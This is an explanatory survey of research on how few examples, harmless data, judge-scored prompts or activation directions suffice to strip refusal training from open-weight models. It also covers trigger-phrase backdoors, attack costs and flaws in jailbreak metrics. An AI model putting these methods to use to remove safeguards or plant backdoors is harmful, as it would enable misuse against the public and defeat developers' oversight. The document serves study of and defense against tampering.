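# How Little Data It Takes to Strip Safety Training from Open-Weight Models

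## Safety training, open weights and what counts as attacker data

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, a developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. This training is easy to remove. Since 2023 researchers have removed it using a few harmful examples, harmless data, a single prompt with no answer attached, or only measurements of the model's internal activity. Comparing these results requires care because the studies do not all use the same measure of data or definition of success.

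### From pretraining to refusal

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how training sets these weights. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions, let alone refusing them. Post-training then includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns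 to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training procedure rewards the better ones. "Fine-tuning" by itself means any further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers use the same methods as for any other skill, pairing harmful requests with refusals or rewarding the model when it refuses. This training makes a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" more probable than a useful answer. What the model learned about chemistry or computer security in pretraining largely stays in the weights. Commercial chatbots often add separate filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, but these run on the company's servers, so a person who runs the weights at home doesn't have to use them.

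A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes layer by layer, depend on the text it is processing. For each token, a layer produces a long list of these numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can then look for the direction from the points for harmless requests to the points for harmful ones. An attacker can interfere with the weights or with the activations. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call both kinds of interference tampering in *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models. They also count accidents, such as a company weakening a model's refusals while adapting it to its own business.

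### Downloading the weights or renting the training

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to a model, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released with their training data and code. For tampering, the important distinction on that scale is between models that outsiders can fine-tune only through an API and models whose weights they can download.

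A fine-tuning API is a service that trains a closed model on a customer's data. The provider runs the training on its own machines, keeps the weights, and gives the customer access to the altered model through its servers. According to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer chooses the data, while the provider controls the training algorithm and its settings and can filter or modify the data before using it. Microsoft scans training data automatically, fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity, and tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI says on its *Safety checks* page that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

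OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quoted a company notice that gives existing active customers until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs.

Once the weights are public, nobody is in Microsoft's position. Whoever downloads them chooses the data, algorithm and settings, and the developer sees neither the dataset nor the resulting model. Hossain and colleagues point out that this rules out any defense that has to act during or after fine-tuning, so any protection must be built into the model before release. The release is also permanent. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still use a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

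### The parts of a dataset

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one training example is a request together with the answer the model should learn to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, uᵢ for the request in example i, aᵢ for the target answer, and sᵢ for the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The quantity gets smaller as the model assigns more probability to the answers in the dataset. Every token of every answer contributes to the sum, so the model learns mostly from the answers, with the requests serving mainly as context. An attacker who uses this method has to obtain or write answers that comply with harmful requests.

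Other methods don't need written answers, so it helps to divide "data" into four ingredients: requests, answers, judgments of answers, and contrasting sets of prompts. The four known ways to remove safety training use different combinations of these.

| Route | Requests | Answers to imitate | Judgments of answers | Contrasting sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Harmful | Yes, answers that comply | No | No |
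| Benign data | Harmless | Yes, ordinary answers | No | No |
| Unlabeled prompts | Harmful, one or more | No, the model writes its own | Yes, scores from a judge model | No |
| Activation directions | Only those in the contrasting sets | No | No | Yes, harmful against harmless |

Harmful examples and benign data have the same structure and differ only in content. Huang and colleagues treat them as two ends of one scale, the fraction p of uploaded data that is harmful, with benign fine-tuning at p = 0. This fraction does not establish intent, because a careless company may upload a few harmful items without noticing, and an attacker may deliberately choose harmless ones.

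The unlabeled-prompt route replaces the written answer with a score. Microsoft (2026) describes a process in which the model produces several answers to a harmful request, and a second model, the judge, rates them by how directly they carry out the request and how detailed and actionable they are. Training then shifts the weights toward the higher-rated answers, and the cycle repeats. The same loop has ordinary commercial uses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes sampling several responses per prompt, scoring them with a grader and updating the model accordingly. When a study of this kind reports that it used one prompt, the count is accurate but omits the many answers the model wrote to that prompt and the judge's rating of each. Those ratings provide the instruction that a written answer would otherwise have provided.

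An attacker who works through the model's activations needs two collections of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, but no answers to either. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, run both collections through the model, average the activations for each, and take the difference between the averages. They do this for each layer and token position they examine, which gives a set of candidate directions, and they choose one by checking on further prompts whether removing it stops the refusals. The method involves no gradient-based training, which repeatedly calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce an error.

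### Costs other than data

The number of examples leaves out much of the effort an attack takes, because a small dataset can be reused over a long training run. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of data, and the same few examples can be used for many steps. In experiments by Huang and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, harmfulness rose substantially as the number of steps on harmful data increased.

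The computing power needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the length of the run. Methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, have greatly reduced it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in fees, though the fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's machines. Data and computing can also partly replace each other. The unlabeled-prompt route needs hardly any data, but the model has to generate several answers for every update, and the judge has to evaluate them all.

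Attackers may also have to search for settings that work. In their main experiments, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of an attack with a model and reported the most harmful result that met their conditions. For two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, one of their attacks used only 64 harmful examples but a search of 30 trials. Reporting the best of many attempts is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, but it is less informative about a hobbyist who tries once with the default settings.

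Skill is the hardest requirement to quantify. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But the work only has to be done well once, because a modified model can be copied like any other file. For example, the makers of Dolphin trained the open-weight model Mixtral further to remove its safety training and posted the result online, so people who download it need no attack data.

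### Measuring harm and retained ability

The simplest measure of success is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers often compute it by searching answers for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". They acknowledge that this method does not show whether an answer is coherent or contains anything harmful, and they add a safety score, for which a second model classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

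Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that receive a 5, so a model that scored 4 on every instruction would have a high average score but a harmfulness rate of zero.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score that reflects both whether a model is willing to answer and how useful the answer is. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safety training, often by wording the prompt in a particular way.) A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT score is then

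score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse and earns 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, and so a score of 0.625. Any refusal scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer with both ratings at the bottom. An average of 0.8 over a test set does not mean that the model answered 80% of the requests; it may have answered all of them fairly well.

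To check the score, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate how fully each of 1,361 answers gave an attacker what the request asked for. Compared with their ratings, matching refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by an average of 0.01.

Phrase matching can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages on which models have had little training, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching, but in 2.7% according to a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The lower figure is not exact, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different judge from the one that Souly and colleagues had checked against people. Their own reading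 of the answers supports it, though. In 31 of 50 final answers from one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English. This attack used prompts and left the weights unchanged, but the same measurement problem applies to models with altered weights.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a probability of 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to an unmodified Llama 2 model 100 times each, and the StrongREJECT-style judge rated at least one answer successful for half of the requests. A fair comparison of a model before and after tampering must give both versions the same number of tries.

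StrongREJECT's harmfulness score rewards answers for being specific and convincing, so a wrong answer can score highly if it is detailed and confident. Souly and colleagues also deliberately chose easy questions, ones that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A high score is therefore evidence that a model complies, but little evidence that it could help with anything difficult. An attacker with a hard task needs the model's full ability. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) suggests that fine-tuning of this kind adds no new undesirable behavior and mostly exposes what was already there. If tampering destroys the underlying knowledge, little is left to expose, and the safety gap (the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and without them) shrinks because the tampered model is less capable.

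For this reason, Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model becomes more compliant and largely keeps its general abilities. They measure ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and accept a relative drop of at most 10%, so a model that starts at 59% must still score about 53%. When they dropped this condition and searched only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%. The resulting model's answers to harmful requests looked dangerous, but it had lost most of the competence needed to make them useful.

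Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, its scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell that far 79% to 89% of the time. A falling MMLU-Pro score is therefore a good warning of wider damage. But the finding does not show whether a tampered model that keeps its score has lost a skill the exam does not test, such as writing code.

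## Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

The most direct way to remove safety training is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Training raises the log-likelihood of those answers, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to them. A model writes one token at a time, so for an answer a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, given a system prompt s and a request u, the log-likelihood is a sum:

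log p(a | s, u) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Each term is the natural log of the next token's probability, given the request and the answer tokens before it. A token with a 90% probability contributes about −0.1, and one with a 1% probability contributes about −4.6, so training can increase the total most by making unlikely tokens more probable. For a request that the model would normally refuse, the unlikely tokens include the first words of a compliant answer.

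### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

Qi and colleagues published the best-known test of this method in October 2023. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a collection of attempts to get harmful output from a model. They turned each example into a single request and answer and checked by hand that it was harmful. Each fine-tuned model then answered 330 test requests, none of which had appeared in the training data. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.

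| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ten examples, which fit into a single batch. They went through the batch five times, for a total of five training steps. They contrast this with the thousands or millions of data points that developers use for safety tuning.

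Most of the effect came from the first ten examples. For Llama 2, they raised the number of top-rated answers from 1 to 165 out of 330. The next 40 examples raised it to 265, and the last 50 left it almost unchanged at 264. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to its highest count after ten examples. Its count dipped by six answers at 50 examples, which is too small a change to interpret.

The middle of the Llama 2 curve is hard to interpret because the larger datasets also meant longer training. Five passes over 50 examples in batches of ten make 25 steps, and five passes over 100 make 50. The rise from 50.0% to 80.3% could therefore come from the additional examples, the additional steps or both. Qi and colleagues report that the number of passes mattered little at 100 examples, but the curve is flat there.

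The ten-example Llama 2 model had a mean harmfulness score of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of its answers scored 5, so the other half must have averaged about 2.2, near the harmless end. The model therefore complied fully with many requests and largely held back on many others, rather than giving moderately harmful answers to all of them.

Pretraining had already given the model the information needed to respond to 330 different requests, which ten answers could not contain. The examples made the model more likely to use that information. This is why the training carried over to requests the model had never seen, and why more examples soon stopped helping, because they repeated what the first ones had taught.

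### Measurements on newer models

Three dataset sizes are too few to show where the curve flattens. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the curve in smaller steps on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They trained on 1 to 30 harmful questions from each of 13 categories, so the datasets had 13 to 390 examples. They tested the models on 1,900 questions from four public benchmarks, after removing any that closely resembled the training questions. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. On a sample of answers, human raters' agreement with this vote was 0.84.

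With LoRA, one example per category was enough to make every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. Unsafety leveled off at about five examples per category (65 in total), and the other 325 added little. Qi and colleagues found a similar plateau between 50 and 100 examples.

Gemma 2 resisted LoRA and the other methods that only train a model to imitate answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues overcame this resistance with preference training, which pairs a compliant answer with a refusal to the same question and trains the model to favor the compliant one. For the other models, some methods needed more examples than LoRA to reach the same effect, and others did little even with all 390. The number of examples needed to remove a given model's safety training therefore depends on the method, and a model that keeps its safety training under one kind of fine-tuning may lose it under another.

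LoRA, the method that needed the fewest examples, also reduced the models' general ability. On four tests of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, Llama 3.1's average score fell from 76.4 to 67.7 and GLM-4's from 78.2 to 69.5, mainly because the models became worse at following instructions. Both are relative losses of about 11%. The two attacks would narrowly fail a standard like TamperBench's, which allows a drop of at most 10%, though on a different exam. Several other methods left general ability almost unchanged.

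In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten synthetic harmful examples. During training, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) climbed steadily, and the activations for harmful prompts moved away from the region that the original model uses for refusal. This confirms that ten examples still weaken the safety training of a model released a year after Llama 2, but they tested only one dataset size.

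Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on 100 harmful question-answer pairs. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral 7B, and from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The rates spanned about 22 points before fine-tuning and about three afterward, so a low initial rate did not indicate resistance to tampering. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw the same convergence among the models they managed to tamper with.

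Llama 3 reached 95.5% and Llama 2 reached 80.0% with the same number of examples, but the two results were scored differently, so they don't show that Llama 3 is easier to strip. Zhang, He and colleagues reused the 330 test requests that Qi and colleagues had written, but replaced the GPT-4 judge with a classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict. The 2023 study counted only answers that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5, while the classifier may well count answers that GPT-4 would have rated 4.

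### Mixing in other data

The experiments so far used only harmful training examples. When these are mixed with ordinary data, their effect could depend on their number or their share of the dataset. Zhang, He and colleagues added 100 harmful pairs to a dataset for teaching models to write database queries and to another of school mathematics problems. The attack success rate on the Llama 3 model was 96.7% with the database dataset and 93.6% with the mathematics dataset, close to the 95.5% from harmful pairs alone. The harmful pairs barely changed the model's mathematics accuracy, which was 84.7% with them and 84.9% without.

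Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, varied the amount of clean data much more widely in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and different numbers of harmful ones, running each combination five times. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of harmful examples. A hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it, as long as the harmful examples were spread evenly through the training.

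However, Souly, Rando and colleagues built a backdoor instead of simply removing safety training. A model with this backdoor complies with a harmful request only if the request contains a particular trigger phrase. For every harmful example with the trigger, the dataset also had a harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. One model trained on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all of those that did not. Learning when to comply is arguably harder than learning to always comply, so simply removing safety training may take fewer examples than building a backdoor. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama 3.1, but the team could not establish why because OpenAI does not disclose how its API trains models.

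The backdoor experiments also show that it is easy to overestimate how much harmful examples damage a model's abilities. On an easy science exam, the model trained with 100 harmful examples fell from 95% to 75%, but a comparison model fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples fell to 50%. Most of the loss therefore came from the ordinary data, and part of it arose because the models had trouble answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

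Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data partly offsets the harmful examples, while adding harmless data on unrelated subjects does little. When Qi and colleagues added refusals to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. Even with 100 refusals, the model was far less safe than the original, whose harmfulness rate was 1.8%.

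Even less safety data can work when it is applied after the harmful training. Zhang, He and colleagues further trained each of their three tampered models on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, which an optimization procedure had selected from 256 candidates. The attack success rate fell to 0.0% for Llama 3, 16.4% for Mistral and 10.0% for Qwen2.5, all below the rates before tampering. A few examples can evidently restore refusals as well as remove them, so whoever trains the model last decides whether it refuses. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can add such a step before it hands over the model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

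### From $200 to $2.50

The computing cost of removing safety training has also fallen. In 2023, researchers removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, using one graphics processor (GPU) and a budget of less than $200. The resulting model refused fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in two benchmarks. By July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) did the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or took half an hour on a free cloud GPU. Newer techniques cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller one.

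The two cost ceilings for the 70-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 80. This only roughly indicates how far the cost fell, since the models are different and $200 was the budget for a whole project. Over a longer period, Volkov puts the training needed at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The savings came from improvements that help anyone who fine-tunes models. LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, storing the original weights at lower precision cuts their size to a quarter, and using the GPU more efficiently makes training about eight times faster.

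Such a run produces a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copies of the model to immediately remove its safeguards.

Volkov's tampered models did almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice exams. But his measure for harmful requests counts attempts to answer, and he points out that a model could score highly while writing gibberish. He judged by eye that the harmful answers were reasonably good and left a proper comparison of their quality for later work.

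His figures also do not show that a handful of examples can strip a large model's safety training. The fine-tuning runs used datasets of about 5,000 and 18,000 question-answer pairs, at least 500 times as many as the smallest set that Qi and colleagues tried. The evidence that small datasets work on large models is much weaker. TamperBench's attack with 64 harmful examples was tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it relied on a search for settings that worked. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhang, Li and colleagues tested models larger than 9 billion parameters when they varied the number of examples on open-weight models.

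Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of open-weight models with up to about 72 billion parameters and, as Souly, Rando and colleagues report, concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Pretraining experiments also suggest that size offers little protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This took about 250 poisoned documents at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If removing refusals works the same way, larger models should not need many more harmful examples than small ones. But writing gibberish on cue is a much simpler behavior than answering harmful requests well, and the largest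 open-weight models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

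## Fine-tuning on harmless data

Every attack dataset discussed so far contained harmful answers, but training can also weaken a model's refusals when no single item in the dataset is harmful. Researchers call such data benign, a term that covers three kinds of data. Ordinary data is data that someone uses in good faith, for example to make a model better at following instructions. Selected data consists of ordinary items that someone picked out because they damage safety. Designed data consists of individually harmless-looking items that someone wrote or altered to weaken refusals.

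### Ordinary datasets used in good faith

In the same 2023 study that tested ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of everyday requests and answers with about 50,000 and 15,000 items respectively. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching language models to discuss images. Each training run went through its dataset once. The table gives the harmfulness rate on the 330 test requests.

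| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the team used before and after training. Training on Alpaca raised the number of top-rated answers from 1 to 53 for Llama 2 and from 18 to 105 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both increases were a little under a third of those caused by ten harmful examples, although Alpaca is about 5,000 times as large.

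Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, on both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, but they could not rule out the pretraining data as the cause. Mixing refusals into the dataset helped only a little. Adding 250 refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

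For newer models, the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu et al., 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca items as a baseline for comparison with a designed dataset. The share of safe answers fell from 94.4% to 88.5% on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, and from 78.9% to 34.8% on SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, some much milder than bomb-making, such as medical or legal advice from an unqualified source. The two tests also used different judge models. A developer who checked the fine-tuned model only with AdvBench would have missed most of the change.

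*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data also damages safety training in models that process audio. The damage depends on the design of the audio encoder.

Safety training can also survive later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that act through software tools. Safety in this setting mostly means avoiding risky actions, such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. Four open-weight models behaved unsafely on these tasks as released, so Plaut first trained them to be safer and then trained them to be more helpful. The share of the safety gain that survived is

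persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence was 84%. Most of the requests in these tasks are legitimate and call for care rather than refusal, so Plaut does not regard the result as contradicting the work on chatbots. The training method may also have helped. Plaut used a form of preference training that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such restraint.

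### Variation between runs

A moderate effect is harder to measure than a large one, because chance can account for more of it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness for every combination of model and dataset, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the SORRY-Bench requests, depending on the seed. That nine-point gap is more than half the effect that Alpaca had on Llama 2 in the 2023 experiment.

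Testing also adds variation, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times with this randomness on, its score changed from test to test, and generally varied more than the original model's. The absolute scores call for caution because the team describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to base versions, which normally have no safety training to lose. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about variation than about how much safety training ordinary data removes.

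Llama 2, which certainly had safety training, shows similar variation. He, Xia and Henderson (2024, *What is in Your Safe Data?*) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on 100 random Alpaca items in each of five runs. It then complied fully with an average of 13.0% of AdvBench requests, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. After 100 random school mathematics problems, the average was 41.0% and the standard deviation 17.5 points. Training on all of Alpaca gave an average of 34.6%, about twice the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured for the same model and dataset, though with different test requests and a different judge. A single run on ordinary data gives only a rough estimate of the damage, but the rise of about 80 points from 100 harmful examples is far too large to come from random variation between runs.

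### Selected items

The average effect of a dataset can hide large differences between its items. He et al. picked 100 Alpaca items that they expected to be especially damaging and compared them with 100 random ones. They used the smallest Llama 2 chat model to make the selection, then trained three other models on the same items. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that each model fully complied with.

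| Model | 100 random items | 100 selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% |

On the smallest model, the selected items did slightly more damage than 100 harmful examples did (65.8%). The advantage of selection shrank from 58 points on that model to 15 on Gemma, which comes from a different developer. The advantage also depended on the source dataset. The best selection from Dolly reached 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

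*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from another method. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B's mean harmfulness score rose from 1.18 before training to 3.47 after training on 100 selected Alpaca items, and to 3.71 after training on 100 selected Dolly items. Training on a set of harmful examples raised the score to 3.55, while training on random items left it near its starting value. The selected items also weakened the safety of six other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

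Harmfulness peaked when Guan and colleagues trained the model on about 50 to 100 selected items and declined with more, possibly because each additional item was less damaging than those already chosen. Even when selected items made up only 1% of a dataset of about 2,000 items, the model became significantly more harmful than after training on random items alone. Most of the damage remained after further training on 2,000 ordinary items. Adding refusals to the training data was a more effective remedy, and as few as five lowered the harmfulness score.

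### Designed items

In 2023, Qi and colleagues built the smallest purpose-built dataset, ten examples with no toxic content, and fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2 and 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the effect of 100 harmful examples. However, the test requests used the same special system prompt and phrasing as the training examples. That wording alone did not overcome the original models' safety training, so the fine-tuning clearly mattered, but the result does not show that the fine-tuned models would comply with a plainly worded request.

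Guo and colleagues used 1,000 designed items and tested the models without this kind of special wording. The table shows, for six of their 13 open-weight models, the share of AdvBench answers that a judge model rated safe. For comparison, the middle column shows the results of training on ordinary Alpaca data with the same settings.

| Model | Before | Ordinary data | Designed data |
|---|---|---|---|
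| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 88.5% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0% | 96.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.8% | 78.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.2% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% | 76.5% | 65.8% |

Across these six models, safety fell by an average of 18 points with ordinary data and 55 points with designed data. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model lost more safety than the smaller one after training on ordinary data, but less after training on designed data. Designed data was not more damaging on every test. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen2 7B gave safe answers 47.7% of the time after training on designed data and 35.7% after training on ordinary data.

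Datasets of 100 to 200 designed items had a negligible effect in this work, so the method needs far more data than the ten harmful examples that removed much of Llama 2's safety training. The figure of 1,000 in the work's title applies only to the open-weight models. For three closed models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, Guo and colleagues used the full dataset of about 52,000 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe answers on AdvBench then fell from 99.6% to 54.0%.

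Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also designed datasets of 1,000 items, but used a different method. Replacing 700 of the designed items with ordinary ones nearly eliminated the effect, reducing the proportion of AdvBench requests that Llama 3.2 3B answered without a refusal phrase from 94% to 15%. When the team instead kept all 1,000 designed items and added 2,000 ordinary ones, the figure was 96% with dialogue summaries and 56% with mathematics problems. About a third of the items were designed in all of these mixtures, so the number of designed items seems to matter more than their share, as Souly, Rando and colleagues found for harmful examples. The comparison is not exact, because the type of ordinary data also differed.

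### What makes harmless data damaging

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the proposed explanations into those about the model and those about the data. One possible cause in the data is that the training answers differ from what the model would have written. Fraser and colleagues had their Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly requests itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It ended up much less harmful than after training on the original answers, and one pass over its own Dolly answers even made it safer than before fine-tuning. The requests and the training procedure were the same, so the answers must account for the difference. Here too, it is uncertain whether this model had any safety training.

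Another explanation is that some harmless items push the weights in a similar direction to harmful ones, so training on them makes harmful answers more likely. He and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (identical directions). It averaged 0.01 for school mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random Alpaca items. This fits their finding that mathematics did more damage, but both values are close to zero, and they offer the explanation only as a conjecture. Mathematics also does not damage every model. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 problems from the same collection, it answered only 3% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase.

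#### Similarity to the safety-training data

Safety training may also be more fragile when its examples resemble the data later used for fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so the team trained its own versions of Llama 2 base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each version learned from 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which were either the most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or chosen at random. The team measured similarity by comparing the activations that the safety examples and the fine-tuning data produced in a model without safety training.

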